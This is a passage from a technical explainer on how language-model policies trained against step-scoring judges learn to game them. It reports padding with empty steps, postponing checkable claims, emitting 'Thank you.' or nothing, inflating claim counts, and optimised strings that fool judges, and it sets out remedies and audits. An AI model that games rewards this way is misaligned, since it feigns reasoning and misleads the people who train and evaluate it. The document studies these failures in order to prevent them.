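| Sum | 9.8 | 3.6 percentage points |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | 2.8 points |
| Delta | 0 | 3.6 points |
| Clip and Delta | 0 | 2.8 points |

For Delta, the calculation is (0.98 − 0.80) / 5 = 0.036. Under Clip, the highest reward a step can receive is zero, which is what an empty step receives. The claim's average reward is 0.2 × (−0.70) = −0.14, and dividing the size of that loss by 5 gives 0.028.

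A claim that the solution depends on will often add more than 3.6 points, so the outcome reward is enough to keep the policy stating it. The outcome reward does much less to preserve claims that only show the reader how the policy got its answer, or claims on problems that the policy almost never solves.

Unlike Clip, Delta also favours postponing a claim until the policy starts to run out of room. If the policy can make the same claim one step later, making it now adds nothing to the chance of success, while an empty step scores 0.18 more. Under Clip, the claim lowers the reward by 0.14 whenever the policy makes it, so the policy can avoid this loss only by leaving the claim out. Delta also ignores the judge's score for the last step, so a policy could move all its risky claims there.

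### Giving credit by the worst step

The rule that Cheng and colleagues used in place of the sum is called min-form credit assignment. If step w has the lowest score in the solution, the credit for step t is

- the lowest score from step t onwards, if t is at or before w
- 0, if t is after w.

In practice, they multiplied each step's score by a weight and then added up the results as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T).

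Low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero the worst step gets all the weight. The team trained with T = 0.1. In the earlier solution with three steps of thinking and six of working, the lowest score is −0.70 and the weighted total is −0.66.

The paper recalculates the credit for that solution with T = 1. The first thinking step's credit drops from +2.54 under the plain sum to −0.14, and the first wrong step gets the lowest credit, −0.32. The update makes all nine steps less likely, so the policy no longer learns to write the thinking and skip the working.

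This weighting almost stops padding, but it only approximates a minimum, so a large amount of filler can still dilute a mediocre step. If a solution has one step that scores 0.50, adding ten empty steps at 0.98 raises the weighted total to 0.54, and a hundred raises it to 0.72. A smaller T would reduce this effect.

The rule still encourages avoidance, because a claim can lower the minimum but never raise it. Later in the run, the policy wrote "Thank you." or nothing.

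### Anchoring the reward to known answers

An outcome reward gives the policy an incentive to answer. When Cheng and colleagues added one for a tenth of their problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% with step scores alone.

Most of that gain comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by only 0.6 points. The two other base models gained 2.0 and 3.0 points overall, so the known answers probably help, but by less than this model's gain suggests. The more stable training described earlier is the clearer benefit. Runs with step scores, with or without known answers, reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the updates required with an outcome reward alone.

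It is surprising that so few known answers were enough. Suppose a perfect no-error judge gives an empty solution 1, and a real attempt is flawless and correct 70% of the time. The attempt then gets an average of 0.7 from the judge. A correct answer is worth another 1, but only on the tenth of problems with known answers, so this adds 0.07 on average. The total of 0.77 is still less than the 1 for writing nothing. If the real judge behaved at all like this, writing nothing still got a higher reward on average, even with the known answers. They may have only kept the policy from drifting towards empty solutions during 500 updates, in which case a longer run might still fail.

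### Using the judge only when every answer is wrong

Another option is to use the outcome to decide whether the judge's scores count. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts with problems on which all of a model's solutions are wrong, so GRPO has no differences in outcome reward to learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got every solution wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

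Their method has three cases:

- If some solutions are right and others wrong, only the outcome reward counts.
- If all are wrong, only the step scores count.
- If all are right, the policy learns nothing from the problem.

This approach is the reverse of *H²R*, which counts the process score only when the answer is right. This approach keeps the original purpose of grading steps, to guide the policy on problems it can't yet solve.

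The method scores a step by adding its own score to those of all later steps:

c_(i,j) = r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,S),

where i is the solution, j is the step and S is the number of steps in that solution. These sums then become advantages by GRPO's usual formula, with the mean and standard deviation taken over every step of every solution in the group.

Summing the step scores rewards padding again on these problems. If the judge gives every step 0.9, a wrong solution with three steps scores 2.7, while a wrong solution with six steps scores 5.4.

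| Step | Three-step solution | Six-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.84 |
| 2 | −0.61 | +1.22 |
| 3 | −1.22 | +0.61 |
| 4 | – | 0 |
| 5 | – | −0.61 |
| 6 | – | −1.22 |

The judge rates all nine steps equally good, but the update favours the opening of the longer solution. It also makes the last steps of both solutions less likely, because fewer scores remain to add up. A policy usually states its answer in those last steps.

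Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages they compute don't change if every c in a group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. This rules out some ways of gaming the judge, but not padding. If the judge scores every step 0.1 higher, c rises by 0.6 at the start of a six-step solution but by only 0.3 at the start of a three-step one.

Despite this, the gate worked well in their experiments. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. With the outcome reward alone, the average was 24.8%.

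| Use of step scores | On every problem | Only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product, as one reward per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of the current and later scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The gate mattered more than the method of combining scores. It probably helps because a habit that the policy learns on impossible problems lowers its reward on problems it can sometimes solve. A policy that has learned to announce a solution and stop will get those problems wrong, and the outcome reward will then favour solutions that give an answer. This works only if training includes enough problems of medium difficulty.

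The advantage over good outcome-only training is small. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 26.6% without step scores. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gated method averaged 43.6%, against 42.0% for ordinary GRPO.

The team also found that, among wrong solutions from the policy trained on the product of step scores, those the judge overrated had more words and more steps than those it scored low. In one published example, about nested circles and squares, the first step only restates the problem by listing the shapes and then the ratio to find.

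### When adding step scores didn't help

Step scores don't reliably improve training even when a developer also rewards correct answers. Agrawal and colleagues added the outcome reward to every step's score on every problem, testing five weights. Larger weights didn't consistently improve results, and accuracy on some benchmarks fell. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

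If answers are easy to check, a developer may do best to leave step scores out of the reward. That removes the incentive for the policy to postpone claims, but it also removes any direct reward for showing the reasoning. If a policy can answer correctly after a few vague lines, training gives it no incentive to write more.

### Rewarding progress

Progress scores go further than a cap because they give an empty step about zero and a useful claim more than zero. Setlur and colleagues call a judge that predicts these scores a process advantage verifier. They call the reference policy, whose chance of success the judge estimates, the prover. In training, the reward for a step is

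(the policy's own chance of success after the step) + α × (the change in the prover's chance of success).

The first part contains the outcome reward. Progress had a large influence because its weight, α, was 5 for a 2-billion-parameter policy and 3 for a 9-billion-parameter one.

The prover has to tell the policy's steps apart, which a very weak or very strong one can't do. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two steps. A prover that succeeds 60% of the time after one and 20% after the other gives them progress scores of +0.2 and −0.2. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for small updates and up to a constant factor, the improvement from one update is at least

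(variance of the prover's progress) + (average of the prover's progress × the policy's own progress).

The first term measures how well the prover distinguishes between steps. The second is negative if steps that help the prover tend to hurt the policy. A good prover therefore needs to distinguish between steps without reversing their ranking under the policy, but it doesn't need to be stronger than the policy.

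In a toy experiment, the policy had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five, and it earned the outcome reward only for the complete sequence. A single number set how strongly the prover favoured the right next token, and the policy started at 5 on that scale. Progress scores helped only for provers in a narrow range, between 8 and 15. With a prover at 10, the policy solved the task every time after 350 updates, about ten times faster than with the outcome reward alone.

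Training language models with progress scores also raised accuracy, by 11 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15 for the larger one. In both cases, accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Progress scores reward a good step even when the solution later fails, so a model can learn from a correct claim in a wrong answer.

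The smaller of the two provers tried in training worked better for both policies, even though the policies overtook it within a few updates. This fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which a claim is worth stating if the policy is more likely than the prover to be right. With a fixed, weak prover, that threshold stays low, so more claims become worth stating as the policy improves.

Errors in the judge are less likely to encourage padding here than with summed scores, because its predictions in the middle of a solution cancel when we add up the progress. The last prediction doesn't cancel, so errors there matter more. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.9 but the answer is wrong, the policy gets 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 in progress rewards, far more than the 1 for a correct answer. A developer can prevent this by replacing the last prediction with the result of checking the answer.

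### Raising the chance of success or only preserving it

A label based on progress can still mark empty steps as good if its threshold is too low. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests for faulty programs. A successful test pairs an input that makes the program misbehave with the correct output.

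They used Monte Carlo labelling, with eight attempts from the point before each step and eight from the point after it. A step was positive if

(share of successes after the step) / (share before it) ≥ 0.9.

A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged has a ratio of 1, so it passes. A step can even lower the chance from 50% to 45% and still pass. The label therefore measures whether a step preserves the chance of success, which most empty steps do.

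Raising the threshold above 1 would require a step to improve the chance of success, but on easy tasks there is little room to improve. If the chance is already 95%, the ratio can't exceed 1.05, so a threshold of 1.1 would reject every step, including the one that finishes the task. Eight attempts also give a noisy estimate of the chance of success. Suppose four of eight attempts succeeded before an empty step and the true chance stays at 50%. The step passes a threshold of 0.9 if at least four of the next eight succeed, which happens 64% of the time. It passes a threshold of 1.1 if at least five succeed, which still happens 36% of the time.

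A second filter probably makes the judge more lenient towards empty steps. Gan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each step was valid in context, and kept only solutions where its verdicts matched the sampling labels at every step. An empty step that got a negative sampling label by chance would usually look valid to the model, so the filter would remove the whole solution. Most of the empty steps that remained would have positive labels.

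The method limits the reward for postponing checkable claims. A test earned 1 for exposing the bug and 1 for the correct output, and the step scores counted only if it did both, so a failed test could never score higher than a successful one. The update also compared each step with the same step in other attempts, so extra steps didn't accumulate reward. The task requires a checkable claim, because the policy has to state an input and an output. But the method doesn't prevent a vague analysis of the bug before a correct test.

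A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 27.69% of 437 tasks, 11 more tasks than the 25.17% it reached with the outcome reward alone. When the same step scores were reduced to one reward per solution, the success rate was 26.77% using the lowest step score and 23.80% using the last.

### Teaching the judge to prefer specific claims

The remedies so far limit the effect of the judge's preferences, but a developer can also change the preferences themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by adding pairs of answers to their reward models' training data. In each pair, one answer had an exaggerated flaw, such as vagueness or needless length, and was labeled as worse.

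After this retraining, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, averaged over five features. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the flawed answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before on a general test of reward models. These averages also cover length, list formatting, jargon and flattery, so they don't show how far the models improved on vagueness, where disagreement started above 50%. A policy could still exploit the remaining disagreement on almost a third of pairs.

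A similar method for steps would be safer with sets of three than with pairs. If every pair ranked a specific claim above an empty step, the judge could learn to reward any specific claim, including false ones. Each set of three would rank a correct claim above an empty step, and the empty step above a wrong claim. For the question about the divisors of 360, the three steps could be, from best to worst, "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 × 5", "Next we factorise 360" and "360 = 2^2 × 3^2 × 5".

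Rubrics can require specific content. Xie and colleagues showed that tying rubric items to individual steps reduced endless rewriting, but the effect on empty steps would depend on how the developer words the items. A step that only promises to factorise 360 satisfies "The step contains no errors" but not "The step states the prime factorisation of 360". If the judge has to quote the factorisation, it can't give credit for the promise. To write items this specific, someone has to know in advance what a good solution contains, and the items may penalise a valid solution that takes another route.

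Formal proof offers a stricter check for mathematics. A developer could translate each step into Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, and mark the first step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. This would help with claims that are true but take a lot of work to verify, which count as bad steps under *VersaPRM*'s labelling rules.

A proof checker has nothing to check in "Next we factorise 360". If the developer lets such steps pass, the break-even confidence is 1, as with any perfect no-error judge. To make claims worth stating, the developer would also have to reward a step for proving something new that the solution needs.

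### The cost of penalising empty steps

Giving empty steps a low score instead can encourage guessing, as neutral labels can. If an empty step scores no higher than a wrong claim, the policy does better by making any guess that might be right than by admitting it doesn't know.

A developer can set the break-even confidence directly by giving 1 to a correct claim, 0 to an empty step and −c to a wrong claim:

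p* = c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, stating a claim raises the expected score if the claim is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 3, it has to be more than 75% likely. Padding earns nothing at any value of c, even if the developer adds up the scores. However, every trivial truth now earns 1, so the policy could replace empty steps with unneeded claims, such as "360 is even" and "360 is more than 100", before doing any work.

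Some steps without new claims are also useful to the policy. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may have to write trivial or repetitive steps on the way to a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that learning to backtrack and verify, habits that score well, can improve reasoning. A judge that penalised every step without a new claim could discourage a model from writing short plans or pausing to reconsider its approach.

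Progress scores handle these cases better because they don't require anyone to decide which steps are empty. If a plan raises the prover's chance of success from 30% to 36%, it scores 0.06. An announcement that doesn't change that chance scores 0, and so does "360 is even" if it doesn't help the prover. The scores depend on the prover, since a strong one may succeed just as often without the plan, which would then score 0.

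The method also needs training problems with known answers, because the judge learns from how often the prover's attempts succeed. A developer can apply the trained judge to problems without known answers, but then can't check the answer to correct the judge's last prediction. A policy has the most to gain from misleading text at that last prediction.

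## How to audit a judge and its transcripts

Before choosing a remedy, a developer can compare how a judge scores empty steps and claims. The most direct test changes only the next step and keeps the prefix (the question and earlier steps) the same.

### Five next steps from one prefix

Suppose the question is how many divisors 360 has and the only step so far is "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 × 5". The auditor writes five possible next steps:

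| Kind | Next step |
|---|---|
| Correct claim | "Adding one to each exponent and multiplying gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24" |
| Wrong claim | "Adding one to each exponent and multiplying gives 4 × 3 × 1 = 12" |
| Hedged claim | "Adding one to each exponent and multiplying probably gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24" |
| Deferral | "Using the exponents in this factorisation, we will now find the number of divisors" |
| Restatement | "Written as a product of prime powers, 360 equals 2^3 × 3^2 × 5" |

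The steps should be similar in length and style, or the judge may react to those differences instead. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), the prompt for wording sound and flawed steps usefully bans words that would give the label away, such as "mistake" and "restates". Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check their edited solutions, then reviewed by hand those whose scores had changed by more than 0.5. An auditor should also review a random sample, because a badly written step can still get an unsurprising score.

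The scores below are invented. Each row is a different problem.

| Problem | Correct | Wrong | Hedged | Deferral | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The deferral beats the correct claim on one problem in four, and the restatement beats it on two. The break-even confidence for the deferral is

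p* = (0.91 − 0.30) / (0.93 − 0.30) = 0.97.

For the restatement, the break-even confidence is 1.02. The auditor needs both measures because the deferral usually loses to a correct claim, yet a policy would still have to be 97% sure of its claim before stating it had a higher expected score than deferring. Averaging the scores before dividing is safer because the judge barely separates right from wrong on problem 4. The deferral's break-even confidence on that problem is 1.25, and averaging the four separate values would give 1.02 instead of 0.97.

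Adding a hedged wrong claim as a sixth step would test whether hedging protects a policy when it is wrong. The auditor should also test the first step of a solution, where Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to make its announcement and stop. If training will use the sum or minimum of the step scores, the auditor should also score whole solutions the same way. With 100 problems, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 problems would halve it.

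### The closest published test

No published test appears to compare all five kinds of step from the same prefix. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) came closest in *EST-PRM*. They inserted restating steps, such as "Let me restate what we have so far", into 4,687 solutions, about half of which had a planted error. In a separate test, they added phrases such as "Clearly" and "By definition". Neither change makes a solution more correct, so neither should raise its score. The table shows how often the average step score rose by more than 10%.

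| Judge | Restating steps added | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 38.8% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 2.8% |

If m restating steps join a solution of k steps, and the original scores stay the same, the average changes by

m / (k + m) × (average restating score − average original score).

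The Qwen judge therefore seems to have scored restatements above the average original step in nearly half of the solutions. It may not have scored them above correct claims, though, because a planted error lowers a solution's average. The test also had no deferring or hedged steps, so it can't give a break-even confidence for them.

### Deleting steps

An auditor can find empty steps in a transcript by deleting a step and checking whether the solution still follows. For example, deleting the opening line "Let us work through this step by step" removes no support for the answer. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a related measure, the probability that a step is necessary. This is the probability that a solution that reached the right answer would have reached a different one if another step had replaced the step being tested.

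Deleting one step at a time can make useful steps look empty. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or altering a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the others. If a solution contains both "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 × 5" and "360 = 8 × 9 × 5", either can be deleted with little effect. A better test is to delete all the apparently empty steps together and check whether the remaining steps still support the answer.

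Problems that the model solves only some of the time make a better test than easy ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a step may add no value because the model was going to reach the same answer anyway, or because the step contains nothing useful. An auditor can't easily tell these two cases apart on easy problems.

The auditor also has to decide who reads the shortened solution. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated how much each step affected a model's answer and found many "decorative" steps with very little effect. A decorative step may still contain a claim that a reader needs in order to check the solution, so the auditor should give the shortened solution to a person or a proof checker as well as to the model that wrote it.

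### Tracking claims during training

During training, the auditor can regularly give the policy the same set of problems and plot reward, accuracy and the number of checkable claims. Claims per step and claims per solution should be separate curves, since padding lowers only claims per step. If reward is rising, the other curves suggest what the policy is learning:

| Accuracy | Claims per step | Claims per solution | Likely explanation |
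|---|---|---|---|
| Flat or falling | Falling | Falling | Avoidance |
| Flat | Falling | Flat | Padding |
| Rising | Falling | Falling | Better answers with less to check |
| Flat | Rising | Rising | Trivial or false claims |

More claims are not always better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubric scores for whole answers to medical and science questions. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

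Every 25 updates, they also had three stronger models check the rubric items that the judge had newly started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, but it stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. An auditor could likewise have stronger judges check the steps that have newly started to pass.

### Rewording and regrading

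Rewording a trained policy's solutions shows how much of its extra reward came from style:

style share = (trained score − reworded score) / (trained score − original policy's score).

Tiwari and colleagues calculated a style share of 43% for one of their policies this way. The calculation needs a control, because rewording can lower any solution's score. In their earlier tests with a larger version of the same judge, rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by 0.02 on average. If rewording had the same effect with the smaller judge, the style share would be about 38%.

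Rewording a solution can't reveal that it is empty, because a replacement such as "Let's take this problem one step at a time" has as little content as the announcement it replaces and may score just as well. To catch empty solutions, the auditor can have a judge quote the text that earns each point, as Wang and colleagues did when they regraded rubric answers. They removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. Most of the fall in scores came from the judge's new verdicts, so the revised instructions probably lowered scores more than the check on quotations did.

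### Training a small policy on the judge

Tiwari and colleagues recommend training a policy against a judge before deploying the judge. The developer combines the judge's scores using the rule planned for the real run, and the result is the only reward. The problems should have known answers, which the developer uses only to measure accuracy. Someone also reads the solutions at regular intervals, because falling accuracy doesn't reveal whether the policy is writing plans, filler or false claims.

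This test can prove that a loophole exists. A judge that gives full marks to an empty solution from a small model will give the same marks to the same text from a large one. But the test can't show whether a large model that also earns rewards for correct answers would use the loophole or find others.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that using a larger policy gives little protection. They repeated the medical experiment with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies wrote better answers, but the share of newly credited items that the stronger models rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. All three policies came from the same model family and were trained on rubric scores for whole answers, so the result may not apply to stepwise judges or to training with outcome rewards.

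A developer can get closer to the real setting with three training runs that use different rewards: the judge's scores, correct answers, and both at the planned weights. If claims per step fall in the combined run but not in the run on correct answers, the judge is the likely cause. The runs need to be long, since Cheng and colleagues' policy improved for more than 200 updates before it started writing "Thank you." Small policies keep the computing manageable. Mahmoud and colleagues' smallest policy took 16 processors about a day and a half to train, while their largest took 32 processors about four days, or roughly five times as much computing.

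Searching for text that fools a judge can miss flaws that training a policy against it would expose. Tiwari and colleagues also used an optimiser to find 100-token strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the string for the small Skywork judge raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924, while the string for the Qwen judge lowered it from 0.287 to 0.245. The Qwen judge therefore looked robust, yet it gave a perfect score to a one-sentence announcement. The string probably failed because it left the wrong steps in place, which kept the lowest step score low, whereas a policy in training can leave those steps out.

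### How well auditors agree

Most of these tests require someone to decide whether a step adds anything. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Kim and colleagues report κ for the labels behind *PRO-Step*'s judge. Their rubric counts a step as bad if it adds no new information, for example by restating the question.

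| Kind of step | Steps | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The raters were two language models, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7. On reasoning steps, chance would produce about 50% agreement, so κ is (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.12. Kim and colleagues say κ is low because judging whether a step gives "new useful information" is subjective. Identifying an empty step requires a similar judgment. But with only 50 steps, the true κ could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.40.

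The research team also labelled the steps in 50 solutions by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them, but did not report κ. Solutions averaged 3.5 steps and only 0.5% of all steps were reasoning steps, so a typical sample of 50 solutions would contain about one reasoning step, too few to settle whether QwQ-32B labels such steps reliably.

Raters may agree more on a narrower question. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had three people decide whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured by a statistic similar to κ, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. An auditor could therefore ask whether a step contains a checkable claim, then whether that claim is new, and use the deletion test to judge usefulness.

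### Extracting checkable claims

Counting claims by hand is slow, so auditors will usually rely on a language model. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, first drops text that nobody could verify, then resolves ambiguous wording from the context, and finally splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it, so a very vague step might add nothing to the count.

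They compared Claimify with three earlier methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

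DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, so claim counts from different methods aren't comparable. Metropolitansky and Larson also point out that splitting claims has no clear stopping point. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains two claims, but someone could go on to extract "California exists".

Other checks had mixed results. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors reviewed 410 claims from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated its source, 13 that made no sense without more context, and only three missing claims. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two people also examined 300 of the claims VeriScore extracted and agreed that 24 were not claims.

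All of these tests used factual prose, so the error rates may differ for mathematics, where "4 × 3 × 2 = 12 × 2 = 24" could count as one claim or two. An auditor should use the same extraction method throughout a training run, repeat the extraction and compare averages over many solutions. A method that always misses an eighth of the claims would still show a trend, but one that misses more as the policy's style changes could create a false trend.

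### Gaming the count

If a developer rewards claims per step, the policy can fill its solutions with trivial truths. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score for accuracy. Removing duplicates would fix that example, but the policy could write ten different trivial statements instead.

Chen and colleagues compared several rewards by how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Their model added true but less relevant statements to its answers.

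| Reward | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of claims | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and number of correct claims | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 54.4% |
| All three, with a large weight on the number of claims | 45.7% |

Adding a judge of relevance largely solved the problem, until the number of claims again carried a large weight.

Weighting claims by relevance requires deciding what the solution needs, and language models do this unevenly. Amatya and colleagues compared a relevance filter's decisions with verdicts that two people agreed on. The filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so an auditor who trusted it would throw out many relevant claims.

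In mathematics, an auditor could instead work backwards from the answer and count only the claims that later steps use. "360 is even" would not count if no later step used it. This rule would also exclude useful independent checks, such as listing the divisors in pairs, so the auditor would need to count those separately. A policy could make the claim look used by writing "Since 360 is even, we can continue", but the auditor could delete the claim and see that the answer still follows.

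The simplest protection is to keep the claim count out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly reinforce inflating it. If the developer uses the count to choose between training runs, that still favors inflated counts, but much more weakly.
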